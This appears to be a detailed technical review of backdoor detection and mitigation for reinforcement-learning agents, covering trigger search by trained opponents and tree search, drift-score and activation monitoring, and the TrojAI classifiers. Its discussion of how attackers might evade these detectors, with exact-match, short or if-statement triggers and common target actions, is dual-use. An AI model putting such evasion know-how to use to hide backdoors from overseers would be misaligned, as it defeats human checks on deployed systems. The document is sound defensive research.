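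They plot the target's total reward after each of the two kinds of trigger, and it falls similarly after both. This supports the idea that the recovered moves activate the failing policy, although agents can lose reward for other reasons.

They also compare the actions themselves using t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a plane and tries to keep similar lists close together. In all four games, the recovered triggers are well separated from ordinary actions. For humanoids, they also lie close to the planted triggers. In the ant game, the planted trigger lies on the border between the ordinary actions and the recovered ones, so the opponent seems to have found something rather different from the planted trigger. The plots are only weak evidence of similarity, because they use randomly selected actions and distances between groups on a t-SNE plot are unreliable.

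A patch recovered by Neural Cleanse has to work on nearly every photograph, but a pseudo trigger only has to make the target fail from the starting position the opponent trained on. This makes the search easier but the result less conclusive, because a sequence that makes an agent fall from one starting position might exploit a weakness the agent would have had without a backdoor.

Such weaknesses exist. In earlier work, an opponent learned to beat a fixed, ordinary agent, and Wang and colleagues adapted that work into their method for training a failing policy. Guo and colleagues argue in their appendix that the pseudo triggers are not natural weaknesses, because the same search finds nothing in benign agents. That argument is stronger the more closely the benign agents resemble the Trojan ones.

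Backdoor removal also tests whether pseudo triggers activate the planted backdoor. Guo and colleagues retrain the target on corrected versions of its failures, which typically takes two to four hours. Against opponents that perform the planted trigger, the repaired agents win more often than agents fine-tuned by Wang and colleagues' method on the same number of samples, by at least 3% in every game. About 1,500 pseudo triggers were enough for the humanoid games, but using more than 1,000 in the ant game made the result worse. The improvement suggests that the recovered sequences share something with the planted ones. But the margin is small in some games, so part of the benefit may come from retraining itself.

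### Ten moves against a 25-step trigger

The opponent activated the backdoor in humanoids with only ten moves, although the planted trigger was 25 steps long. This shows that the defender doesn't need to reproduce the whole trigger or know its length.

The BackdooRL experiments help explain this, since even a five-step pause made the humanoids win far less often. Ants responded much less to short pauses, which fits Guo and colleagues' choice of a 40-step performing phase for them. The defender still needs a rough idea of how long to act, but doesn't have to match the attacker's choice.

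Using ten steps also makes the search space smaller, but it is still too large to enumerate. With three levels for each of the humanoid's 17 joints, there are about $10^{81}$ ten-step sequences.

### Longer triggers are easier to find

Guo and colleagues then varied the length of the planted trigger from 10 to 50 steps without changing the detector's settings. The detector worked across this range and succeeded on more seeds when the trigger was longer.

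A longer trigger would be far harder to detect if the defender had to find the one correct sequence. For a humanoid with three levels per joint, going from 10 to 50 steps raises the number of possible triggers from about $10^{81}$ to about $10^{406}$.

One likely reason is that longer triggers produce stronger backdoors, as longer pauses generally did in Wang and colleagues' tests. A victim that fails more reliably gives the opponent its bonus more often, and the failure is easier to tell from bad luck.

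A longer trigger may also give the opponent more ways to activate the backdoor. Suppose the victim reacts to any ten-step stretch of the trigger. A ten-step trigger contains one such stretch and a 50-step trigger contains 41, and the opponent needs to imitate only one. Longer triggers also put more trigger steps into each poisoned training game, which could teach the victim to respond to a wider range of movements. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

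Whichever is right, the result counts against the first half of the 2022 claim as Guo and colleagues state it. Extra length enlarges the search space, but in their experiment it made the backdoor easier to find. The difficulty depends on how precisely the victim recognises the trigger, and the victims here seem to recognise it loosely.

A backdoor would be much harder to detect if an attacker could train the agent to react only to a complete and exact 50-step sequence. None of these agents was trained to ignore near misses, so the experiment doesn't show whether that is feasible. The agent would have to remember every move accurately, and small differences in starting position would change what it sees. A short trigger is a simpler way to evade this detector, but it tends to weaken the attack, at least for ants.

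### How fair are the benign agents?

The detector raised no false alarms on 200 benign agents across the four games, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1.5%, provided that those agents are a fair comparison.

In three of the games, the Trojan and benign agents use different types of network, according to the appendix to the first version of Guo and colleagues' paper. All the Trojan agents use an LSTM, but the benign agents in You Shall Not Pass and both versions of Run to Goal use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without memory. In Sumo, both groups use an LSTM.

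The difference matters during the idle phase, when the opponent stops moving. An agent with an MLP chooses its action from the current observation alone, so the opponent's earlier moves now affect it only through the positions of the two bodies. If the agent has kept its balance, it can carry on normally. An LSTM retains information about the strange moves, which could continue to disturb its play even without a backdoor. Some of the detector's success in these three games could therefore come from distinguishing LSTMs from MLPs.

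Guo and colleagues also trained the benign agents with PPO, which lets an agent learn from its own mistakes, while the Trojan agents learned by copying recorded games, as in BackdooRL. An agent that has only copied good play may cope badly with situations that the recordings don't contain, such as an opponent moving strangely. This difference in training applies to Sumo as well.

A better control would be an LSTM agent trained to copy the winning policy in games without triggers. It would have the same memory and kind of training as the Trojan agents, but no backdoor. If the search found nothing in such agents, the case for pseudo triggers would be much stronger.

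The two groups match most closely in Sumo, where detection is also easiest because even an untrained opponent's movements can set off the backdoor. The detector raised no false alarms in Sumo, which shows that an LSTM alone isn't enough to produce a detection. This result is less informative about the other games, where the agents have different skills to learn.

Other results make it unlikely that network type explains all the detections. All the Trojan agents use LSTMs, yet the detector's success rate varies with what the attacker planted. It is higher for longer triggers, and higher for agents that learned to fail quickly than for those that stop or act at random. If the detector were responding only to a weakness of LSTMs, these choices should matter much less. The backdoor is probably responsible for most of the detections, but the reported false-alarm rate could still be too low for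 benign agents with memory.

### When a fall counts as detection

The test for humanoids is less general than the description of the method suggests. Guo and colleagues describe a detector that looks for a collapse in reward, but they apply that test only to ants. In the three humanoid games, the opponent earns its bonus if the target falls because, they say, a Trojan humanoid has to fall to lose.

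The defender therefore needs to see the robot's body as well as its rewards, and to know in advance what failure looks like. This is easy in simulation. Chen and colleagues use the same criterion for humanoids, checking for a sudden drop in the height of the body's centre of mass. They note that applying this kind of rule to another task requires knowledge of that task. An agent that trades shares or assigns jobs to machines may have no equivalent of a fall.

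Falls are normal in Sumo, where a player wins by making the opponent fall. Testing for a fall is still reasonable here because the test lasts only 60 steps, the opponent stands idle for 50 of them, and a competent humanoid should be able to stay on its feet for that long. A backdoor that made the robot walk the wrong way or let its opponent pass would lose some games without making the robot fall, so this version of the detector would miss it.

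The ant results are therefore the better test of detection from reward alone, and they are weaker than the humanoid results. The lowest success rate is 11.6%, compared with 36.6% for the humanoid, and the recovered triggers look less like the planted ones. A defender can make up for the lower rate by using more seeds, as long as the target's reward falls soon enough after the trigger for the drop to be detected. The detector also classifies the agent only as a whole, so it can't identify which steps of a later game are unsafe, a limitation that *PolicyGuard* tries to address.

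## Reward-only detection by tree search, and the head-to-head test

The trained opponent in *PolicyCleanse* learns from each game only through small changes to its network. If its moves make the suspect agent stagger at step eight, the next game still begins from the starting position, and the opponent may not produce those moves again. A defender with a simulator can instead return to the position where the agent staggered and try other moves from there. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen and colleagues, May 2026) does this. Like *PolicyCleanse*, it looks for opponent moves that make the agent do badly, and it needs neither the agent's weights nor its value network. The paper also compares the two methods with each other and with random search.

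### A tree of opponent moves

They adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used in strong Go programs. It builds a tree of simulated games, mostly exploring branches that have scored well so far but also some it has rarely tried. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) had already used the method for a related task, finding the most likely ways for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to let two planes come too close.

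In *Plan2Cleanse*, each node is a state of the game and each branch is one action by the opponent, so a path of ten branches is a ten-step candidate trigger. The suspect agent stays frozen and responds as it would in a real game. The score of a path is the agent's discounted reward with the sign reversed, which makes a high score bad news for the agent. Each round has five steps:

1. The program follows the tree from the root to a node where it will try something new.
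2. It picks a new opponent action at that node.
3. It simulates one step of the game with that action and the agent's response, and records the reversed reward.
4. It plays on to a fixed depth, which is called a rollout, and adds up the further reversed rewards.
5. It updates the scores along the path back to the root.

The second step is the difficult one for robots. In Go a program can list the legal moves, but an ant's action is eight real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. Chen and colleagues borrow a solution from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization*. The actions already tried at a node divide the space of possible actions into Voronoi cells. The cell of action $a^{(i)}$ contains every action that is closer to it than to any other action tried there:

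$$\mathcal{V}(a^{(i)}) = \{a : \|a - a^{(i)}\| \le \|a - a^{(j)}\| \text{ for all } j \ne i\}$$

With probability $\omega$, the program draws the next action from the whole action space. Otherwise it draws from the cell of the best action so far. To do this, it can draw random actions until one is closer to the best action than to any of the others tried, which avoids computing the cell's shape, a hard problem in 17 dimensions.

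This works well when actions close to a good one are also fairly good. Kim and colleagues assume this is true near the optimum when they prove that their method converges. For a backdoor, it means that actions close to the trigger should also do the agent some harm.

### One expansion by hand

Suppose red, the opponent, has a single joint, so its action is one number between −1 and 1. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$. The program has reached a node one move below the root, where it has already tried three actions.

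| Action tried | Score | Its cell |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.2 | −1 to −0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 to 1 |

The cell boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring actions. A uniform draw would land in the best cell 32.5% of the time. The program's draws land there about 80% of the time, because it takes 70% of them from that cell and some of the other 30% fall there too.

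Say it draws 0.8. Red moves its joint, blue responds, and blue's reward is −0.1, so the reversed reward is 0.1. During the rollout blue starts to stumble, and the discounted reversed rewards come to 2.0. The new action scores

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 2.0 = 1.9,$$

which is the best result at this node. The boundary between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.7, so the best cell now runs only from 0.7 to 1, and most of the next draws will fall in that narrower range.

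The program then updates the move that led here, using the best continuation it has found:

$$\hat Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

If red's first move earned a reversed reward of 0.2, its score rises from $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.01$ to $0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.91$. If the new action had scored only 0.3, the first move's score would have stayed at 1.01. Averaging over the four continuations would have given the first move only 0.90, because the three weak continuations would pull down the average. The average would be a poor guide for a defender who needs only one sequence that works.

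### Replaying the candidates

Kim and colleagues point out that taking the maximum is enough because their environments are deterministic. If chance plays a part, the maximum also keeps high scores that came from luck. For example, an agent might trip at random once in a hundred games, and whatever red was doing at the time could get a high score.

Chen and colleagues therefore replay the best sequences and keep those that reliably make the agent fail. For ants, the reversed reward during the replay needs an anomaly index of at least 4, as in *PolicyCleanse*, but the opponent in the 500 reference games moves randomly instead of standing still. The test can therefore also detect backdoors triggered by an opponent standing still. For humanoids, the agent has to fall during the replay.

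The third environment is a simulated mobile-phone network. The agent decides which base station serves each device and how much power to use. The attacker controls one device, which sends a crafted sequence of signal measurements. A sequence counts as a trigger if it cuts off another device whose signal had been stable.

### The head-to-head results

Chen and colleagues trained ten Trojan policies per environment with the BackdooRL method, mixing 2,000 normal episodes with 500 poisoned ones. They designed some triggers by hand, such as a bent limb, and drew others from random stretches of actions. They sorted the network agents into three groups by how reliably the trigger worked. Each detector had 500 seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds on which each detector found a trigger.

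| Agents | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Network, highly responsive | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, moderately responsive | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, least responsive | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Tree search did much better than *PolicyCleanse* in four of the five rows. *PolicyCleanse* did slightly better on the highly responsive network agents, but the standard deviations there were 0.016 and 0.027, so the two methods did about equally well.

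Chen and colleagues, who ran the comparison, invented one of the two methods, and the budget may have favoured it. They argue that the 60.9% *PolicyCleanse* reached on humanoids fits its original learning curve, which they put at 80% after 3,000 episodes.

Chen and colleagues also treat one of Guo and colleagues' training iterations as one episode, which may be wrong. Guo and colleagues needed about 154 minutes for 1,000 iterations on a humanoid. If each iteration was one 60-step game, they simulated only six or seven steps per second, which is very slow for a small network and a physics simulator, though they may have timed several seeds together. If each iteration instead contained many games, Chen and colleagues gave *PolicyCleanse* much less experience than it had in the original tests.

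Chen and colleagues also give less evidence about false alarms than the earlier paper does. They report that their search found no triggers in benign models, but they don't say how many they tested, whereas Guo and colleagues tested 200. They also don't say what type of network the models used, so the open question about benign agents with memory applies to both detectors.

### What random search achieved

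On ants, random search, which tries random moves, did almost as well as *PolicyCleanse*, which trains an opponent. The difference was 0.009, with standard deviations of 0.235 for random search and 0.175 for *PolicyCleanse*. On humanoids, random search nearly always failed.

These rates give a rough estimate of how common working triggers are. Assume that every episode is an independent trial with the same chance $p$ of activating the backdoor. The success rate over 1,000 episodes is then

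$$S = 1 - (1-p)^{1000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - (1-S)^{1/1000}$$

For ants, $S = 0.586$ gives $p \approx 0.00088$, or about 9 activations in 10,000 episodes. For humanoids, $S = 0.030$ gives about 3 in 100,000. By the $1/p$ rule, random search would need on average around 1,100 episodes to activate an ant's backdoor and 33,000 to activate a humanoid's.

The assumption of equal chances is a simplification. The large spread for ants suggests that some Trojan ants are much easier to set off than others. If so, the average fraction is higher than 9 in 10,000, because the easy cases soon reach a success rate of 100% and can't raise the average success rate any further. Random moves may also never work on some seeds, and a longer random search wouldn't help there.

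Some successes in the ant test could be due to chance, since the test accepts any sequence whose result is far enough from those of random sequences. If rewards were normally distributed, about 3 random sequences in 100,000 would exceed an anomaly index of 4 even without a backdoor. That is far below 9 in 10,000, so chance probably explains little of the result.

Chen and colleagues suggest that random search does well on ants because an ant's range of motion is more constrained, which gives random moves a fair chance of resembling a trigger. Search-space size alone would make the ant's backdoor harder to find. The paper's tree search acts for 60 steps against ants and 10 against humanoids. If random search did the same, an ant sequence contained 480 numbers and a humanoid sequence 170. At three levels per number, that makes about $10^{229}$ ant sequences and $10^{81}$ humanoid ones, yet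 the ant's backdoor was about 29 times easier to set off. The longer run may have helped by giving more chances for some stretch of moves to work.

The network agents are further evidence against judging difficulty by the number of dimensions. Random search did worse in the network simulator than anywhere else, even though Chen and colleagues describe control there as lower-dimensional than in the robot games.

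A defender willing to run many trials could still use random search on humanoids. At 60 steps per trial, 33,000 trials take about 2 million steps, less than half of what 25 *PolicyCleanse* seeds would take on ants. If one successful seed is enough to call an agent infected, 99 seeds of random search would give a 95% chance of catching a typical Trojan humanoid. *PolicyCleanse* would need four seeds and *Plan2Cleanse* one. For the least responsive network agents, random search would need 199 seeds, *PolicyCleanse* 24 and *Plan2Cleanse* three. These figures assume that all agents in a group are equally detectable, so an agent that is harder to detect than the rest of its group would need more seeds.

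### Why the trained opponent fell behind

In the ants environment, Guo and colleagues' opponent earns its large bonus only when it triggers the backdoor, and training evidently did little to help it do so for the first time within 1,000 episodes.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two robot-planning tasks where rewards were rare and came late. In one, which involved packing boxes into a storage room, PPO (the algorithm that *PolicyCleanse* uses) and another reinforcement learning method packed at most 8 boxes, while even the weakest tree search packed 13. The learned policies settled on plans that earned early rewards but prevented better ones. Packing boxes is quite different from triggering a backdoor, but the result supports Chen and colleagues' view that a trained opponent can get stuck where a tree search would keep exploring.

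The network results suggest that unreliable triggers are a second reason for the gap. *PolicyCleanse* fell from 0.949 when the backdoor responded almost every time to 0.121 when it responded rarely. Random search stayed between 0.013 and 0.020 because it seldom found a suitable sequence, even when the trigger was reliable. PPO learns from many games, so a sequence that works once and then fails several times earns mostly penalties. The tree search's maximum backup keeps the one good score, so the program goes on exploring nearby. That would explain much of the gap, although Chen and colleagues did not test the maximum against an average.

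*Plan2Cleanse* also has a reliability problem, as it missed the trigger on about a quarter of seeds in the hardest group. A replay test that requires the agent to fail consistently could reject a real trigger that works only occasionally.

Backdoors are also harder to detect when the failure is less visible. When Chen and colleagues grouped the network scenarios by distance from the base station, detection was hardest for nearby devices, because their strong ordinary signal masked the damage. For distant devices, *Plan2Cleanse* reached 0.72 and *PolicyCleanse* reached 0.40.

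The sequences it recovers are still mostly pseudo triggers. In each environment, Chen and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from each of 100 recovered action sequences to one planted trigger. The average was 2.51 on humanoids and 1.88 on ants, compared with 3.70 and 2.38 between the planted trigger and ordinary play. The recovered sequences were closer to the trigger than ordinary play was, but not very close, so a loose resemblance was enough to make these agents fail.

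### Search cost and search depth

Chen and colleagues report that their method needs an average of 46 simulated steps to discover a valid trigger on humanoids, compared with 765 for *PolicyCleanse*. On ants, it needs 384, compared with 1,296.

The numbers can't be the average number of steps needed to find the first trigger on a seed. *PolicyCleanse* found nothing on 39.1% of humanoid seeds after 1,000 episodes. Even if each episode counted as only the ten steps in which the opponent acts, those failures alone would bring the average to 3,910 steps. The figures probably leave out the failed seeds or divide all the steps by all the triggers found. Dividing by all the triggers would overstate the efficiency of a method that finds one trigger and then collects dozens of its neighbours, as sampling near the best action tends to do. The tree search still seems to need fewer steps, but a defender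 shouldn't expect 46 to be enough for testing an unknown humanoid.

As with *PolicyCleanse*, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger's length. When Chen and colleagues varied the search depth, the success rate rose up to a moderate depth, then levelled off and stayed high over a broad range. Changing $\omega$, the probability of drawing from the whole action space, made little difference.

The method treats a pixel patch in an Atari game as a trigger of length one, so it needs hardly any search. The program divides the frame into 49 squares, paints over each in turn, and checks whether the agent changes its action. If exactly one square has this effect, it gets a vote. Across four patch designs, between 70% and 94% of the votes went to the trigger's correct location. But this procedure needs frames that already contain the trigger, unlike the search in the robot games, which has to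 produce the trigger itself.

### A simulator that can go back

To try a second action at a node, tree search has to return to exactly that state, whereas the opponent trained in *PolicyCleanse* needs only to start new games from a fixed seed. Chen and colleagues assume the defender has a simulator, and point out that developers of robots and self-driving cars commonly have one. They also say that a new search can start from any state in the middle of a game, which would let a defender look for triggers that work only late in an episode.

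A saved state has to include the agent's LSTM memory as well as the positions of the two bodies, because the memory may hold the only record of the trigger. A defender who runs the agent's program can copy the memory along with everything else. If the supplier offers the agent only through a query interface and keeps the memory on its own server, the defender could restore the bodies but not the memory, and the two would no longer match.

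The defender could then replay the game from the beginning. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses this approach for simulators whose internal state is hidden. If the tester controls every source of randomness, the same actions lead back to the same state. Lee and colleagues similarly designed a tree search that needs only control of the simulator's random-number generator. Replaying is slow for late triggers, though, because a ten-step trial that begins at step 300 takes 310 steps instead of 10.

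Chen and colleagues argue that their method tolerates a moderately inaccurate simulator because it compares short runs. They didn't test errors in the simulated physics, which could make a sequence work in the simulator and fail on a real robot, or the reverse. They did test adding random noise to every reward, which hardly changed the success rate and caused no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. That is as many episodes as 100 full searches, so the false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3% per seed.

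The defender must also decide what counts as failure. The test could be a fall, a lost connection or an unusual drop in reward, and the first two require knowing the task. Chen and colleagues see this as flexibility, because a defender can turn any bad outcome into a score when the original reward is uninformative. When they replaced the robots' rewards with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, the success rate stayed close to 1. It is unclear what guided the search in that experiment. The search looked 60 steps ahead for ants, but Wang and colleagues' fast-failing ants took 223 steps on average to lose, so most rollouts would have ended before any reward arrived.

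### Triggers the search can miss

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't cover the whole action space and may miss triggers that are very unlikely to occur. They recommend repeating the search with several seeds. Lee and colleagues likewise note that search-based testing in general can find failures in systems too large to check exhaustively, but usually can't prove there are none.

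More seeds help when each has a reasonable chance of success. They help much less if the agent ignores near misses, because then no partial score guides the search towards the trigger, and tree search has little advantage over random search. The Trojan agents in the robot games and the network simulator were all trained with BackdooRL, which doesn't teach an agent to ignore near misses. The high success rates therefore apply to backdoors that also respond to approximate versions of the trigger.

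### Replanning during play

After detection, *Plan2Cleanse* monitors the opponent's actions without changing the agent's weights. When the opponent's action is close to a known trigger, the program searches again, simulating slightly altered versions of the agent's action and choosing the one with the highest predicted return for the agent. Each replaced action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot games and about 50 steps, or 26 milliseconds, in the network simulator.

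On humanoids, replanning raised the backdoored agent's win rate against an opponent using the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, while *PolicyCleanse*'s retraining raised it to 39.7%. An agent with no backdoor won 47.0%. Since the backdoored agent did better than this with replanning, some of the gain must come from looking ahead in a simulator, which would probably help any agent.

*PolicyCleanse* did better on ants, with 40.3% of games won compared with 31.3% for *Plan2Cleanse*, even though *Plan2Cleanse* had found triggers on far more seeds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ant's fast dynamics and to its failure being subtle and spread over many steps. Their planner looks only about five steps ahead, and a failing ant can take more than 200 steps to lose, so the simulated returns may barely differ between good and bad actions.

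## Monitoring studies: detectors that do not look for the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* have to set off a backdoor to detect it, which may be impossible if the agent responds only to one exact sequence. A defender can instead monitor the agent during play for signs that its backdoor is active. The number of possible triggers then hardly matters, because the attacker supplies the trigger. The delay between trigger and failure becomes useful, since a humanoid that takes 40 steps to fall gives the defender time to intervene.

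### A drift score for action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues published at IJCAI in 2026, watches the probabilities that a policy assigns to its actions. From clean runs, the defender records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. During play, the program measures how many standard deviations each action's current probability $p_k$ lies from its mean, $d_k = (p_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$. With $K$ actions, the behavioural drift score (BDS) of that step is half the sum of the squares:

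$$\text{BDS} = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \cdots + d_K^2}{2}$$

A small constant added to each $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent can move left, stay or move right. In clean play, the mean probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Step | Left | Stay | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Slight shift | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
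| Backdoor active | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 82 |

In the last row, the probabilities lie −4, −2 and 12 standard deviations from their means, so the score is (16 + 4 + 144) / 2 = 82. During clean play, the score averages $K/2$, or 1.5 here, because each squared deviation averages 1.

To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average score with a tail statistic. It estimates how densely the run's scores are packed around each value, using a kind of smoothed histogram, and counts the share of steps whose scores fall in sparse regions. The cutoff for "sparse" is the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs, so about 5% of clean steps fall below it. The program converts both numbers into standard deviations from their clean averages and adds them:

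$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(z_{\text{BDS}} + z_{\text{tail}})$$

The detector flags a run if the measured value exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 also raises an alarm.

Suppose clean runs have an average drift score of 1.5, varying by 0.2 from run to run, and a tail share of 5%, varying by one percentage point. If the backdoor is active for 10 steps of a 1,000-step run, the average rises to 2.3 and the tail share to about 6%, so the combined score is (4.0 + 1.0) / √2 = 3.5. The threshold is about 1.6 if clean runs follow a normal distribution. Ten steps are enough to exceed it because the drift score squares each deviation.

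BehaviorGuard can also intervene during play. If the drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores for five steps in a row, it starts to override the agent on about half of the steps, using the action that was most common at that step number in clean runs.

### What the drift score can miss

The score compares each step with an average over all situations, so it can miss a backdoor in a very decisive agent. For example, if an agent always puts probability 1 on a single action and chooses each of its three actions a third of the time, every mean is 1/3 and every standard deviation is 0.47. The score is then (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.5 whichever action the agent picks. A backdoor that made it move right forever would get the same score at every step as clean play. Real agents are rarely this extreme, but an attacker could make detection harder by choosing a target action that the agent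 already uses often.

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoored policy drifts even without its trigger, because it has to bias its action probabilities for the backdoor to activate reliably. If so, a defender could detect the backdoor before deployment, but this depends on which agent produced the clean runs used as a baseline. If the suspect agent did, the baseline already includes any permanent drift, so the comparison can't reveal it. If another agent did, a difference may only mean that the two agents learned to play differently. The competitive detection tests compare 1,000 clean episodes with 1,000 triggered ones in each game, so they measure how well the method recognises a backdoor only once it is active.

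### Detection and recovery results

BehaviorGuard's area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The table gives win rates in three competitive games. In You Shall Not Pass, the backdoored agent won 18.3% of its games against an opponent using the trigger. With BehaviorGuard, it won 47.8%, close to the 48.7% it won when the opponent did not use the trigger.

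| Condition | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo | Run to Goal (ants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 48.7% | 33.0% | 49.9% |
| Trigger, no defence | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Trigger, ordinary retraining | 27.7% | 27.8% | 37.4% |
| Trigger, BIRD | 43.6% | 29.3% | 42.4% |
| Trigger, SHINE | 47.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| Trigger, BehaviorGuard | 47.8% | 36.6% | 49.7% |

Yu and colleagues write that SHINE struggles with the action-sequence triggers in these games. The evidence for this is weak, since SHINE is within one percentage point of BehaviorGuard in two of the three. Across 1,000 games, only the gap in the ant game is unlikely to be due to chance.

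The methods differ more clearly when the attack changes. Yu and colleagues compare games with different scoring by using a mitigation rate, the share of the lost performance that a defence restores. In the game You Shall Not Pass, BehaviorGuard's rate is (47.8 − 18.3) / (48.7 − 18.3) = 0.97.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
| Reward-constrained | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
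| Sequential, single agent | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Sequential, team of agents | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

A reward-constrained attack limits how much the attacker changes the training rewards, which makes the backdoor hard to detect from rewards. In the single-agent sequential attack, a patch appears in each of the four corners of the screen over four consecutive steps, and the agent then starts taking bad actions. BehaviorGuard performs best against all three of the harder attacks, and its lead is largest where rewards are least informative.

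These rates measure how well the agent plays after the defence has acted, so they don't show whether BIRD and SHINE missed the trigger or found it and repaired the agent badly. SHINE's rates above 1 come largely from Breakout and Space Invaders, where its retraining may have improved the agent. BehaviorGuard doesn't retrain the agent, yet the triggered Breakout agent scored 518 with it, compared with 445 for the same agent without a trigger. That is surprising, because the substitute action depends on the step number and ignores where the ball is. Yu and colleagues attribute such over-recovery to "regularization effects" but don't elaborate.

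BehaviorGuard is also faster. It took 35 minutes on average in the single-agent games, including 1,000 episodes of play, while BIRD took 1.3 hours and SHINE took 6.75 hours. Recording the clean baseline took more than half of the 35 minutes.

### Why the pattern reverses in competitive games

In the Atari games, a clean agent's drift scores are close together, and a backdoor spreads them out. In competitive games, a clean agent's scores vary widely because it has to react to its opponent. A BackdooRL agent follows a fixed strategy for losing, so its scores are unusually close together. The tail statistic can then make a backdoored run look safer than a clean one. If the tail share fell from 5% to 2% in the example above, $z_{\text{tail}}$ would be −3.

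For games with several agents, Yu and colleagues add a third term, the average change in density from one step to the next, to catch abrupt changes when the backdoor activates. It may also help with the reversal, since halving the spread of the scores doubles the height of their density curve, which makes the changes between steps larger. In the three competitive games, adding this term raised the AUC from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raised the share of triggered episodes detected from about half to about 90%.

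The published procedure still flags only high scores. It gives each term a weight, and a negative weight could correct for the reversal, but Yu and colleagues don't report the weights. An AUC of 0.80 without the new term means triggered episodes usually scored higher than clean ones. Either some weights were negative, or the triggered agents' scores clustered around a high value.

A bigger gap is that the paper doesn't explain how the drift score applies to humanoids. The score needs a probability for each of $K$ actions, but a humanoid's action is a list of 17 real numbers. One could replace the probabilities with the policy's average output for each joint, or divide each joint's range into bins, but Yu and colleagues describe neither. Their multi-agent procedure still takes a list of action probabilities, and they name continuous actions as future work, even though they count these same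 games as their continuous-action tests. The recovery in You Shall Not Pass is hard to interpret without knowing what the monitor measured there.

### Watching only states and actions

*PolicyGuard* avoids this problem because it reads the action the agent took, whether a button press or a list of joint movements. Its Gaussian process takes a complete episode as input, which isn't available in the middle of a game. *PolicyGuard* therefore joins the steps played so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, computes the uncertainty at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

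The researchers tested it on the first four steps after each trigger, because their agents needed at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari games and ten in MuJoCo. The average AUC was 0.856 for patch triggers and 0.859 for triggers based on an opponent's movements, where SHINE reached 0.796 and PolicyCleanse 0.718. The benign steps came from different agents than the backdoored ones, so part of the score may reflect which agent was playing.

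*PolicyGuard* also tested a backdoor written as an if-statement, which a supplier could hide behind a query interface. *PolicyCleanse* then did no better than guessing (0.503), while *PolicyGuard* reached 0.878. The paper attributes this to the backdoor no longer being in the learned parameters, but the search in *PolicyCleanse* never used those. A likelier reason is that an if-statement may require an exact match, so inputs close to the trigger no longer make the agent fail. If so, the size of the search space really matters for this kind of backdoor, and monitoring still works.

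### Unusual activity inside the network

A defender who has the policy's weights can also monitor its neurons. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) applies this method to triggers that look like a natural part of the game. The agent crosses a grid with a river of lava and three extra lava squares. When the extra squares line up with the river to form a cross, the backdoor activates and the agent walks into the lava.

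The detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes to find each neuron's normal range, for example from its 2nd to its 98th percentile. It flags an episode if too many activations fall outside these ranges. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Vyas and colleagues chose this version from nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds by comparing results on triggered episodes, which a real defender wouldn't have. A defender could still choose a threshold from the false-alarm rate on clean episodes, but it might not be the best one.

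The cross is visible in a single observation, so the experiment doesn't test action-sequence triggers. The same approach might work on an LSTM's memory of such a trigger.

### Learning from labelled agents

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a detector by Acharya and colleagues that can warn of a backdoor without any trigger appearing. The detector shows the agent clean observations and computes how much a small change in each input would alter the agent's action scores and value predictions. It passes these sensitivities, with a measure of how uncertain the agent is about its actions, to a classifier trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored.

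The method therefore needs value predictions as well as weights and labelled agents. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, provided collections of labelled agents. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* released one in July 2023, containing agents trained to cross a lava grid, a known share of them backdoored. NIST added a randomised version in August. Participants began that round with a single example, according to Majurski (2023) in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*.

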